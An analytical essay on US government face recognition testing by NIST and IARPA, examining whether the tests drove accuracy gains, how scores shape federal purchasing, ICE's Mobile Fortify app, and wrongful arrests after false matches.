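Since about 2022, the easiest parts of the test have had little left to measure. In late 2018, the lowest miss rate on any mugshot trial was 0.038%, or 58 of 154,549 searches. NIST examined the remaining errors and found that some involved bruised or bandaged faces or photos taken many years apart. Others involved pictures with no face or clerical errors in the names, such as pictures of different people filed under one name, which no algorithm can correctly match.

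At NIST's 2025 conference, Brendan Klare of ROC, an American face recognition company, compared the ten best verification algorithms of the previous three years with the ten best older ones (Klare 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*). Accuracy had barely changed on mugshots, but errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 on border photographs, about 1.3 on kiosk photographs, and more than 3 on faces turned at least 45 degrees from the camera. Klare asked whether the algorithms or the people who labelled the photographs are wrong when all the best algorithms disagree with the label on the same pair of mugshots.

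Klare found that identification still had room to improve, particularly for watchlists and large mugshot galleries. Later reports support this, though they come from the trade press and from companies that sell the technology. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), NEC's best algorithm missed 0.15% of listed people when false matches were limited to 1 in 1,000 searches. That would be a twentyfold improvement on the 3% of early 2021 if the gallery was equally large, but a much smaller improvement if it was not. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security announced that it ranked first on the gallery of 12 million and that its errors on border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reported that the gaps between vendors were narrowing and that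 companies now competed on scale and on side views.

Side views matter for surveillance because people walking down a street do not face the camera. In 2019 NIST reported that a few algorithms could match a side view to a gallery of frontal portraits about as accurately as the best software of 2010 had matched two frontal ones. NIST called this a long-sought milestone. By 2025, according to Klare, several algorithms ranked the right person first in about 95% of such searches of 1.6 million people. These were police photographs taken at close range in good light, and results would be worse with street camera images, but turning away from the camera still offers far less protection than it did in 2010.

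### Did the testing cause the progress?

NIST's claim to have "fostered" the improvements is hard to refute because the word is vague. A testable version is that public testing drives accuracy, in which case accuracy should rise faster while the tests are running.

The dates do not fit that well. NIST tested mugshot searches in 2010 and 2013, and even the best developer improved by less than a third between those rounds. NIST did not run that test again until February 2018. Nearly all of the twentyfold gain, the biggest recorded advance in the technology's history, came in that gap. NIST did other work on faces in those years, including a video evaluation, and from February 2017 companies could enter its verification test. Some developers may also have been preparing for a round they expected.

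Deep learning fits the dates much better, and developers themselves told NIST that it was behind their gains. Deep neural networks need many faces to learn from. Early research used pictures of about 10,000 people, and later work used about 10 million. Most of this research concentrated on news and social media photographs, which exist in such quantities only because people post them online. It is impossible to tell from NIST's results how much of the gain came from scraped pictures and how much from better networks, because NIST supplies no training data and developers do not disclose what they train on.

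Commercial demand was growing too. Romine quoted an industry estimate that the market for all biometrics would reach $59 billion by 2025. Phone makers, banks and airports would have paid for better face recognition even without NIST's rankings. But a ranking may decide which company they buy from, and a company that expects this has a reason to spend more on accuracy than on salesmanship. Private investment and public testing may therefore have strengthened each other, in which case their effects could not be neatly separated.

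Academic researchers also competed hard on their own public benchmarks, but NIST thought these were the wrong ones. One, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was an easy verification task that tolerated many false matches. A larger successor, MegaFace, counted only how often the right person came first. A government checking a new face against millions of records needs very few false matches, and neither benchmark rewarded that. NIST restarted its identification test in 2018 partly to measure it.

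This allows a fairer test of the target effect. If developers work towards what NIST rewards, they should have improved faster after 2018 at strict thresholds than at ranking the right person first. Between June 2018 and early 2021, the miss rate at the strict threshold, in searches of 12 million people, fell from 10.5% to between 3% and 5%, a factor of two to three and a half. The rate of failure to rank the right person first fell from 0.27% to about 0.1%, a factor of a little under three. The two rates therefore improved at about the same pace. This is only weak evidence against a strong target effect, because the ranking failure rate was already approaching its floor and NIST published both rates.

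NIST's online table for verification sorts algorithms by their errors on border photographs by default. Klare observed that most people treat this order as the official ranking, although it reflects only one of seven sets. Developers who cared about rank would therefore have worked hardest on border photographs. By Klare's figures, errors on those photographs fell by a factor of 1.5 in three years, faster than on mugshots or kiosk pictures but only half as fast as on faces turned far from the camera. The researchers who built the first deep networks had been working on that last problem, using social media photographs. The general direction of the field seems to have affected progress more than the order of NIST's table did, although the sets also differ in how much room they left for improvement.

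NIST's test probably spread the new methods and ranked the companies that used them. A developer in a small country could learn for free that its algorithm made a hundred times more errors than the leader's, and could try again four months later. Unknown companies can also rise quickly. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, described how TrueSight Laboratories, a "mystery" American developer, shot up the identification table soon after first entering the verification test. Without a test that every buyer recognises, such a company would have had no quick way to show that its software was as good as NEC's.

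Romine told Congress that NIST's mission was to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness, and that its biometric research aimed "to advance the use of biometric technologies". NIST's scientists can measure honestly under such a mission, but the agency would count faster progress as a success of the programme, so its own statements about whether the programme caused that progress deserve some caution.

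### The face mask studies of 2020

The pandemic created something close to an experiment. Before March 2020, few developers had much reason to care about faces in medical masks. Within weeks, travellers around the world were wearing them, and NIST began to measure how masks affected face recognition.

NIST had no large collection of photographs of masked people whose identities it knew, so it made one. Its staff digitally added masks to existing photographs of travellers at the US border, varying the masks' colour, shape and coverage of the nose. They then had the software compare each masked image with an unmasked portrait from an immigration application. The first study, published in July 2020, used 6.2 million photographs of about a million people and tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic.

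The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked pictures and about 5% of masked ones. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of the masked pictures. Failures became more common as masks covered more of the nose. These were verification errors, in which the system rejects a genuine traveller. Wrong matches between different people stayed level or fell slightly.

NIST published a second study at the end of November 2020. It covered 152 algorithms, including 65 submitted since mid-March. Some developers had reduced their errors on masked faces by up to a factor of ten compared with their earlier entries. The best algorithms now failed on between 2.4% and 5% of masked pictures. These results came about eight and a half months after the start of the pandemic, and only four months after NIST published the first set of scores.

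Some of the leading developers' gain on masked faces was probably a target effect, the result of work on the new task NIST had set, though a smaller one than the tenfold figure suggests. That figure describes the developers who improved most, and large jumps had happened before without any change in the task. In 2018 some developers cut their errors fivefold in four months. A weak company that replaces its whole algorithm will do better on every kind of picture, masked or not. The leaders' results are more informative. Their error rate roughly halved, from about 5% to 2.4%, whereas at the average rate of improvement from 2013 to 2018 it would have fallen by a factor of about 1.6 in the same time.

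Even that part may owe little to NIST. The pandemic brought developers both a new test and demand from customers within the same few months. An airport whose gates stopped recognising passengers would have complained to its supplier even without a study, and the supplier could have drawn masks on its own photographs. NIST did not know which of the new algorithms had been designed with masks in mind. Some must have been in preparation before the July scores came out, and comparing entries from before and after that date would better show whether the scores made a difference. No group of developers faced the pandemic without the NIST test, so the studies cannot separate the two causes.

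NIST's mask results do show how fast the industry can adapt when it has a reason to, which matters to anyone who hopes a measured weakness will limit the technology. In July 2020 a reader could have concluded that a cheap mask defeated most face recognition, which would have pleased protesters and worried the police. By December that finding was out of date for the best products. NIST had described the weakness precisely enough for developers to work on it, and both NIST and the developers regarded the loss of accuracy as a fault to fix. NIST's *FRTE/FATE/IREX Submission Form* still lists face masks among the subjects on which developers can have their software tested.

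## Intelligence-agency challenges for faces in video and at a distance

Most of the photographs in NIST's continuous test show people who knew they were being photographed. US intelligence agencies also wanted to identify people who had not posed, using pictures taken at odd angles, in crowds or from hundreds of metres away. They funded research on this problem and tests in which the task was surveillance.

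### Janus

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies. In June 2013, it briefed possible contractors on a face recognition programme called Janus. Two months earlier, investigators of the Boston Marathon bombing had been confronted with thousands of images from phones and security cameras. In *Janus Proposers' Day*, Burge (2013) said that "the time of mugshot-to-mugshot matching is past" and used the Boston investigation to illustrate the need for the programme.

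Existing systems usually picked the best frame from a video and compared it with a mugshot. Janus contractors had to combine all the available pictures of a person, however poor, into a single model of the face. Their targets became harder over three phases. The software always had to accept 85% of same-person pairs, but the share of different-person pairs it could accept fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and then 1 in 10,000. The number of people in the data also grew, from 500 to more than 10,000.

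Even the last target was far too loose for automatic alerts, because most searches for someone not among the 10,000 people on file would have returned a false match. Burge said that the system would give an analyst its results and a way to understand them, rather than identify anyone itself.

The Janus programme ran from 2014 to 2020. Documents that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained through a lawsuit show FBI and Pentagon officials working on software for street cameras, drones and police body cameras, according to Gizmodo's *The FBI Tested New Facial Recognition Software on Subways and Street Corners* (2023). Some of the test images came from a small unmanned aircraft flying over a marketplace. The results of Janus went into Horus, a face search tool that the government provided to a Defense Department counterterrorism office.

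### The Janus benchmarks

Janus also gave outside researchers a benchmark to compete on. In the early 2010s many of them used Labeled Faces in the Wild, on which the best algorithms accepted about 99% of pairs showing the same person and only 1% of pairs showing different people. Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition*, pointed out that the dataset's creators had collected the pictures with a standard face detector. It found only faces turned roughly towards the camera, so the test left out the hardest pictures.

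For IJB-A, the first Janus benchmark, the organisers chose 500 people from around the world, including politicians and film stars, and downloaded 5,712 images and 2,085 videos of them. Online workers then drew boxes around the faces by hand and marked the eyes and nose. In each round of the search test, the software searched for 167 people in a gallery that contained only 112 of them, so software that returned a match for everyone would make errors.

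In the first tests, a government algorithm designed for such pictures missed 95% of the listed people at a false positive rate of 1%. In verification, it accepted only 20% of genuine pairs when it accepted 1 in 1,000 false ones. By 2018, Oxford researchers had trained a neural network on VGGFace2, a collection of more than three million web photographs. It accepted about 92% of genuine pairs at the same rate of false acceptances, and it missed about 12% of listed people in the search test.

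IJB-A was too small to measure errors at strict thresholds, so the organisers enlarged it. *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset* describes a version with 1,845 people, and its successor, IJB-C, has 3,531. Harvey and LaPlace (2021) found in *IARPA Janus Benchmark C* that many of the people in IJB-C are activists, artists and journalists. The organisers had looked for videos with clearly named speakers, which favours people who give public lectures. One person in the dataset is Jillian York, a digital rights activist who has opposed this kind of surveillance. A government contractor took 41 frames of York's face from a lecture on YouTube, and nobody asked York or mentioned it afterwards. The organisers had chosen videos with licences that allowed reuse, but someone who lets others copy a lecture has not necessarily agreed to help intelligence agencies recognise faces.

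### Two public tests in 2017

NIST published its first Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE) in March 2017, with support from the Department of Homeland Security. Sixteen companies had submitted 36 algorithms in December 2015. NIST ran them on video of people who were mostly unaware of the cameras, in places such as a transport terminal and a sports arena. Actors played the people on the watchlist, and in the terminal most of the other faces belonged to passers-by.

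Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017), in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, set the threshold for the terminal so that about 20 hours of video produced ten false alerts. The best algorithm then missed 20% of the actors with 480 people on the list and 35% with 48,000. Some experienced developers' algorithms missed more than 90%. In the arena, one company's algorithm missed more people when the cameras were higher, 43% at 1.83 metres above the floor and 63% at 2.44 metres. These results gave a police force good reason to doubt a vendor's demonstration on passport photographs.

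The second test, IARPA's Face Recognition Prize Challenge, offered $50,000 in prize money. NIST ran the entrants' software on photographs they had never seen, including side views, backlit faces and distant shots of people who had not noticed the camera or had ignored it. The identification prize was for missing the fewest listed people while returning a false match in no more than 1 search in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu Tech ranks first in ID accuracy at Face Recognition Prize Challenge*.

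Yitu, a Chinese company, won that prize. NtechLab, a Russian company, won the prizes for verification accuracy and search speed. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition improving 'at breakneck speeds'* (2017) reported that NtechLab's chief executive said Russian police were already using its software on security camera footage. The contest showed US agencies which companies were ahead, wherever they were based. It also gave those companies a US intelligence agency's prize to show to customers, regardless of how the customers planned to use the software.

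NIST repeated the video test in 2024, this time with IARPA's support. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) ran the new algorithms on the old footage and allowed the same number of false alerts in each scene.

| Scene | People in the gallery | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
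| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Television journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The concourse and arena footage each had only 50 actors, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the overall change is far too large to be chance. In 2015 the luggage pictures came from webcams, and NIST considered them typical of the poor cameras in banks and convenience stores. Nine years later, the best software missed almost nobody in them. A city could have benefited from most of this progress without new cameras.

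### BRIAR

IARPA's next programme, Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR), began in November 2021 and was due to last four years. Its contractors had to identify people from 300 metres or more, through air distorted by heat, or from watchtowers and drones looking down at 20 degrees or more. Because faces are often blurred at that distance, they could also use gait and body shape. IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025) lists counterterrorism, border security, and protecting troops and transport facilities among the intended missions.

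No suitable footage existed, so the programme made its own. The first two collections yielded 1,300 hours of outdoor video and more than 350,000 images of 1,055 people, according to *FarSight* (2023). By 2025 the training data alone covered 3,194 people, filmed in different clothes and from up to a kilometre away.

The most detailed results come from Michigan State University, which leads one of the two teams that reached the last phase. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) tested their system, also called FarSight, on difficult footage of 424 people, much of it from long range or from above. They searched two galleries of almost 900 people each. The table gives the share of searches that placed the right person in the top 20, and the share of listed people the system missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

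| What the system used | Top 20, face visible | Top 20, face unusable | Missed, face visible | Missed, face unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 80% | 43% | 57% | 83% |
| Gait | 93% | 91% | 76% | 78% |
| Body shape | 83% | 79% | 83% | 87% |
| All three | 96% | 91% | 45% | 69% |

The system was still poor at automatic alerts, missing 45% of the people it should have found even when the face was visible. But an analyst looking through 20 candidates would usually have found the right person, even when the face was unusable. Covering one's face would then offer much less protection than it does against an ordinary camera. This result may not hold on a much larger scale, because 20 candidates are about 2% of a gallery of 900 but would be a far smaller share of a national database.

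In NIST's own tests, which used a long lens, cooperative subjects and a gallery of 48,000 people, Hom and colleagues found that face recognition was possible at 300 metres even through very turbulent air. Accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

In a separate face-only NIST comparison on the BRIAR footage, FarSight missed 32% of listed people at a 1% false positive rate. The other remaining team, Systems & Technology Research, missed 54%, and two commercial products missed 53% and 66%. FarSight's lead probably overstates how much better its method is, because Michigan State had trained it on footage from the same collections, showing other people, which the vendors presumably had not seen.

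### Actions and tattoos

NIST also tested software that recognises people's actions and marks on their skin. From 2008 to 2017, its TRECVID workshops on video search included a task called surveillance event detection. The Home Office supplied footage from Gatwick Airport near London, and the entrants' software had to find people who were running, pointing, embracing, meeting or putting down an object. The score combined misses and false alarms, so lower was better, and a system that reported nothing would have scored 1. Many entries scored close to 1 or higher.

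None of those actions is a crime, and the software did not need to identify anyone. A system that detected these actions well would let a guard find everyone in an airport who had hugged someone or left a bag. Years of annual testing did not produce a reliable detector, which suggests that choosing a task is not enough to make a field succeed at it.

The tattoo challenge, which NIST ran in 2014 and 2015 with FBI sponsorship, caused much more trouble. NIST gave research groups about 15,000 photographs of tattoos, including many that officials had taken of prisoners. The groups tried to find other pictures of the same tattoo, match tattoos to sketches, and find similar tattoos on different people. The best algorithm ranked another picture of the same tattoo in the top ten in about 99% of searches. For similar tattoos on different people, the figure was only about 15%.

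The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to the project in 2016. It argued that prisoners were in no position to refuse, and that the researchers had not obtained the proper ethical review beforehand. It also objected to the search for similar tattoos. A tattoo of a crucifix or a political slogan can reveal what someone believes, so software that links people with similar tattoos could help police map a religious or political group. NIST said that the work was not human subjects research and that it was testing how well software matched images. The EFF later reported that NIST had altered project documents after the criticism.

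NIST and the EFF were partly arguing about different things. NIST could truthfully say that its test measured only image matching, but the people in the photographs had not agreed to take part, and a good score on the similarity task would have been a step towards the use the EFF feared. NIST later ran a larger tattoo evaluation, which concentrated on finding the same tattoo. The criticism may have influenced that choice, but the 15% score was reason enough to drop the similarity task.

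### How a task directs research

Raji and Fried found that whoever creates and pays for a face dataset strongly influences its tasks. The BRIAR papers show how this affects the technical work. The programme scored teams partly on how well their software rejected people who were not in the gallery, so Liu and colleagues simulated such searches during training, explicitly to align what the software learned with how the evaluation would score it. This and other changes cut FarSight's miss rate from 79% to 45% when faces were visible.

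In the first video test, some companies' algorithms did well when NIST counted only whether the right person ranked first, but badly when it set a strict threshold. Grother and colleagues thought the developers had neglected strict thresholds, much as academic researchers had.

A test can also widen the range of problems that researchers consider normal. In 2017 NIST put drones and gait outside the scope of its video evaluation. By 2024 it had added drone footage, and IARPA was funding gait recognition. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) cites BRIAR as evidence that identifying people from the air is quickly becoming an important research area. Companies can also come to want such tests. ROC (2024) expected large gains on difficult footage to continue, so it urged NIST to make the video evaluation one of its permanent benchmarks.

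The case that testing had a strong effect is weaker for ordinary security cameras. Misses on the concourse footage fell from 35% to 5% over nine years in which NIST didn't repeat its video evaluation. The Janus benchmarks and the Prize Challenge ran during that period, but deep learning and commercial demand would probably have brought large gains anyway, as with mugshots.

Few private customers need to recognise someone's walk from half a kilometre away. The government supplied the money, footage and scoring for that task, and it is hard to see who else would have done so on this scale. Between FarSight's two versions, its gait recognition improved from accepting 19% of genuine pairs to accepting 66%, with 1 in 1,000 false pairs accepted. The contracts paid for this work and newer vision models made it possible, so the test was not the only cause, but the choice of task determined what the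 money and models were used for.

### Harms, limits and protection

These programmes directly measured one harm, the false match. In 2017 Grother and colleagues listed the detention of an innocent person among its possible consequences. In their 2025 presentation on the video test, Hom and colleagues cited Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. The Federal Trade Commission had banned the chain from using face recognition for surveillance, for a period of five years, after finding that its system had produced thousands of false matches.

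IJB-A's organisers recorded each person's sex and skin colour, and used them to make verification harder by pairing people who were alike in both. They could also have required researchers to report error rates for each group, but did not. Software could therefore top the table while failing far more often on dark-skinned women, and the required scores would not show it.

The first video evaluation came closest to recommending limits on use. Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody should deploy such a system before assessing its purpose, alternatives and errors. They called for small watchlists and human review of every match. They also warned that if wanted people would hardly ever appear, that was a reason not to use the system, unless missing one would be disastrous. This advice would have helped an honest buyer, but it concerned whether surveillance would work and be worth the effort.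 A government with an accurate system and a short list of dissidents could have met all of these conditions.

None of the face recognition programmes aimed to measure how well people could protect themselves. Grother and colleagues noted that hats, sunglasses, masks or a lowered head could defeat recognition completely, but they left deliberate evasion out of the test, and NIST left it out again in 2024. Some of the results, such as the effects of distance and camera height, are still useful to someone who wants to avoid recognition. The sponsors saw these effects as weaknesses to overcome. Kim and colleagues, all of whom also worked on FarSight, count the ability to recognise faces covertly among the technology's advantages.

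Some people involved worried about how agencies would use the results. Erik Learned-Miller, who had helped create Labeled Faces in the Wild and later worked on Janus, told The Washington Post that he had wondered what the intelligence agencies really wanted to do with the research. According to Gizmodo, one academic researcher said that federal agents had tried to distinguish between the surveillance they planned at home and abroad. Burge's targets for Janus covered accuracy, speed and scale, but none would have required the software to maintain that distinction.

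## How test scores enter US government purchasing

The US State Department has supplied photographs for NIST's tests and bought software that NIST tested. It provided the visa photographs for the 2002 vendor test, and in April 2011 it agreed to provide more so that NIST could compare commercial algorithms, according to a letter that the U.S. State Department (2019) released under freedom of information law. In June 2018 it chose IDEMIA, a French company with a large American business, to screen faces in passport applications. According to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*, the department cited IDEMIA's accuracy in NIST's tests, which was better than that of other suppliers from outside Russia and China.

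This is good evidence of a selection effect, because it has a named buyer, a date and a stated reason. But the department compared IDEMIA only with companies from countries it was willing to buy from, so foreign policy had already narrowed the field before the department used the score to choose a winner. IDEMIA also held contracts for the department's passport cards, and officials may have used the ranking to defend a choice they would have made anyway. Even then, the ranking would have helped them, because a losing bidder would have struggled to dispute a government measurement.

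### Do agencies always check?

Benji Hutchinson, who ran federal operations for NEC's American arm, told Wired that "Federal agencies don't make buying decisions without checking with NIST". NEC usually ranks near the top in NIST's tests, so it gains if buyers believe this, but someone who sells to federal agencies also knows what their officials ask about. "Checking" could mean anything from setting a minimum score in a tender to glancing at NIST's website.

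In the same month as the State Department's purchase, the FBI gave IDEMIA's national security subsidiary an order worth up to $87.5 million to maintain and upgrade the software in the bureau's biometric system, including the part that handles faces. According to the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG), this was a sole-source order, meaning that the FBI did not seek competing bids. Officials may have looked at IDEMIA's test scores, but they did not use them to choose between rival bids. An agency that has built a national system around one company's proprietary templates may also find that a rival's better score does not justify the cost of switching.

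A written rule requiring suppliers to take NIST's test would be stronger evidence than a vendor's remark. An individual agency can include this requirement in its own tender, but in May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed requiring evaluations for federal use as something Congress might consider.

### What vendors do with a ranking

Ever AI, an American start-up, was much less well known than NEC or IDEMIA when it entered the verification test in 2018. It tied for first place on "wild" images, which show people who are not cooperating with the camera, and had the best results of any American company. Its chief executive, Doug Aley, told Wired that a "pretty steady stream of customers" had followed, along with new interest from government agencies.

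The test probably helped Ever AI, because a small company has few other ways to get a federal official's attention. But Aley did not say how many customers there were, and an agency's interest may not lead to a contract. Demand for face recognition was also rising quickly, so some of those customers might have come without the ranking.

Aley also showed how a vendor can use a result in its marketing. ID Tech quoted him as saying that the evaluation made Ever AI "the de facto leader of mission-critical face recognition in the US". In Identity Week's *US firms catch up in NIST test*, the company promoted its nationality along with its score, stressing that American buyers were reluctant to use foreign technology. Ever AI later renamed itself Paravision and kept making this pitch. In March 2024, Perala (2024) noted that Paravision was the only Western company in the top five of one verification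 ranking and tended to advertise itself as the West's most accurate vendor. It failed to match 5 in 10,000 genuine pairs, while the second-place company, from the United Arab Emirates, failed to match 4. For most buyers, a gap that small would matter less than where the supplier is based.

NIST also publishes results for many kinds of picture, so several companies can truthfully claim first place at the same time. In January 2024 NEC announced that it led four of eight identification categories, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. It came second in three others and third in the last. IDEMIA's August 2026 announcement likewise highlighted the categories in which it did best. Such announcements are evidence of little beyond what companies think will impress buyers.

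Some vendors claim more than the test results support. In a submission to a federal health agency, IDEMIA said it held "NIST-validated biometrics contracts" with intelligence agencies, federal law enforcement and police in all 50 states. NIST measures algorithms and has always said it does not endorse products. An official who read "validated" could easily think that NIST had approved IDEMIA's systems for those uses.

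ROC, the company whose researcher Brendan Klare spoke at NIST's 2025 conference, won its second federal biometrics contract of 2026 in September. Burt (2026), in *Second US federal biometrics contract win of 2026 for ROC*, reported that the Justice Department would use ROC's face recognition and other video analysis tools in criminal investigations and that the contract could exceed $64 million. ROC takes part in NIST's tests, and its scores may have helped it win the contract. It is equally possible that the department preferred an American supplier or wanted ROC's video tools, which do far more than match faces.

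### High scores without contracts, and contracts without scores

Test scores alone do not decide which companies win US government contracts. In the 2018 identification test, Microsoft came first, followed by three companies from Russia and China, then Ever AI. Several of that year's top performers were Russian or Chinese companies that the US government had not approved as suppliers, according to Biometric Update's *IDEMIA’s latest facial recognition algorithm with strong NIST test results now available*. The test did little to help these companies sell to the US government, though Yitu told Wired that customers in China and elsewhere asked about its results.

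Amazon, by contrast, sold its Rekognition software to local police and federal investigators without entering the test. By December 2019, 99 developers had submitted 189 algorithms for NIST's study, and The Washington Post remarked on Amazon's absence. The company said that NIST could not easily test Rekognition because it was part of Amazon's cloud platform and could not run separately. That may have been an obstacle, since NIST runs every entry on its own computers. Police bought the software anyway, without an independent score to compare with those of Amazon's competitors.

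The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California ran its own test, using Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, and the errors fell disproportionately on members of colour. The total depends on the threshold the ACLU used, and a police force can learn little about its own system from a search of a few hundred politicians. NIST's absence from this market also hurt Amazon, because the best-known figure came from the company's critics.

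Police purchases from Clearview AI are harder to explain by test scores. The company had police customers before 2021, when NIST published its first result for a Clearview algorithm. It mainly offers them a gallery. Clearview claims to have collected more than 70 billion face images from the internet, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, so police can search for people who have never had a mugshot taken. NIST tests every algorithm on the same gallery, so its scores don't reflect the gallery that distinguishes Clearview from other vendors. A mediocre algorithm with pictures of nearly everyone may be more useful to an investigator, and more dangerous to the public, than an excellent one with pictures of a few million people.

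A good NIST result could reassure a police chief who was already interested in Clearview, or help answer a city councillor's question about accuracy. It would then serve more to justify the purchase than to decide which product to buy, and the company's early customers evidently bought without it. Clearview's later federal sales also seem to have involved little competition. In 2026 the Bureau of Indian Affairs announced plans to buy six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations without inviting other bids. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reported that the bureau had already been using the software for months.

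### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has an app called Mobile Fortify that lets an agent point a phone at someone's face and look up who they are. According to user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the agent can see the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. The public learned of the app in June 2025. By February 2026 agents had used it 100,000 times, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

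The algorithm behind ICE's Mobile Fortify app comes from NEC. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, named the company in its 2025 inventory of AI uses, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. ICE did not license the algorithm from NEC. The phone sends each picture to the Traveler Verification Service of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s facial recognition app is new*. CBP developed that service to check travellers at airports and borders. ICE could therefore give its agents a leading algorithm without choosing one itself, relying on whatever testing CBP had used for its airports.

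In January 2024, NEC's algorithm was 99.88% accurate in searches of mugshots of 12 million people, failing about once in 800 searches. It also ranked first on the much poorer kiosk pictures, so a buyer who needed an algorithm for poor photographs would have had good reason to choose it. ICE's phones may run a different version from the one NIST tested, but the differences between NIST's test and ICE's use of the algorithm on phones matter more.

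| | NIST's mugshot test | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Picture for the search | A police photograph taken in custody | A phone picture taken during an encounter |
| Gallery | 12 million people, one picture each | Government databases with hundreds of millions of images or more |
| Correct answer | NIST knows it in advance | The agent is trying to find it out |
| After a wrong match | NIST counts an error | An agent may detain the wrong person |

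The size of the gallery alone could make a large difference. 404 Media gave the number of images as 200 million, and Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) later put the contents of the databases behind the app at more than 1.2 billion. Suppose that CBP used a threshold at which 1 in 1,000 searches for people who are not in a gallery of 12 million returned a false match. Under NIST's standard model, the same threshold would give a false match in about 1 in 60 such searches with 200 million images, and about 1 in 10 with 1.2 billion:

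$$1-(1-0.001)^{1.2\text{ billion}/12\text{ million}}=1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of the app's error rate. CBP may use a stricter threshold, which would cause more misses, or search only part of the collection, and NEC's algorithm may not fit the model. Many of the people whom agents scan are in the databases, and a good picture of the right person will usually score higher than a lookalike's. But the calculation shows why nobody should apply a score from a test on 12 million faces to a collection a hundred times as large.

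In 2025, during an immigration raid in Oregon, agents scanned a detained woman and the app returned two different names. A CBP official testified that both were wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. One bad case among 100,000 scans doesn't show how often the app fails, but it refutes ICE's statement to lawmakers that a result is a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status, which agents should trust over a birth certificate. NIST's tests could not have supported that statement, because they measure how well an algorithm determines whether two pictures show the same person. Even with a perfect match to an immigration file, the agent still depends on the file being correct and up to date.

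EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) pointed out that the most recent known DHS policy forbade staff to use a face match as the sole basis for enforcement. WIRED later reported that DHS had approved the Mobile Fortify app after removing department-wide limits on face recognition and dismantling its central privacy reviews. DHS could relax those limits without any change in test scores.

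DHS planned to give the app to local police who help enforce immigration law. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that more than a thousand agencies could get access. According to ICE's own privacy paperwork, people cannot decline a scan, agents may scan citizens, and the government keeps each picture for 15 years even if it matches nobody. Bloomberg News found that agents had used the databases while detaining protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

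### Wrongful arrests

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute argue in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* that laboratory scores give buyers a false picture of how the technology works on the street. They say NIST's pictures are too good, its galleries too small and its subjects too unlike the people whom police will scan. Webcam pictures make up only 14% of the images they discuss, and even those come from a service desk rather than the street.

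The complaint about picture quality is the strongest of the three for police work. The Policing Project calculates from NIST's results that the best algorithm makes seven times as many errors with webcam-quality pictures as with good ones. American police have searched with grainy security footage and artists' sketches, and without regulation nothing stops them. The complaint about gallery size applies to Clearview and DHS, but less to a town whose police search their own mugshots, since NIST's gallery of 12 million is much larger than theirs. Considering gallery size alone, NIST's results may overstate the error rate for those police.

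By March 2026, at least nine people in the United States, most of them Black, were known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false face match, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at more than a dozen. Both figures include only known cases. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in its first five years of use, and known mistakes elsewhere don't show how many of those arrests were wrong.

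Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault after police ran a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft in 2020 because of a poor surveillance image. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. New Jersey police jailed Nijeer Parks for ten days and overlooked obvious evidence that he was innocent.

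In each case the software produced a bad lead and officers then failed to check it properly. A better algorithm might have prevented some of these arrests, but perhaps fewer than its scores would suggest. If police set no threshold and the culprit is not in the database, every face the software returns belongs to an innocent person. A more accurate algorithm may then return someone who looks even more like the culprit, whom an officer or a witness would find harder to reject. NIST's most widely quoted figure, the share of people in the database whom an algorithm finds, does not measure this danger.

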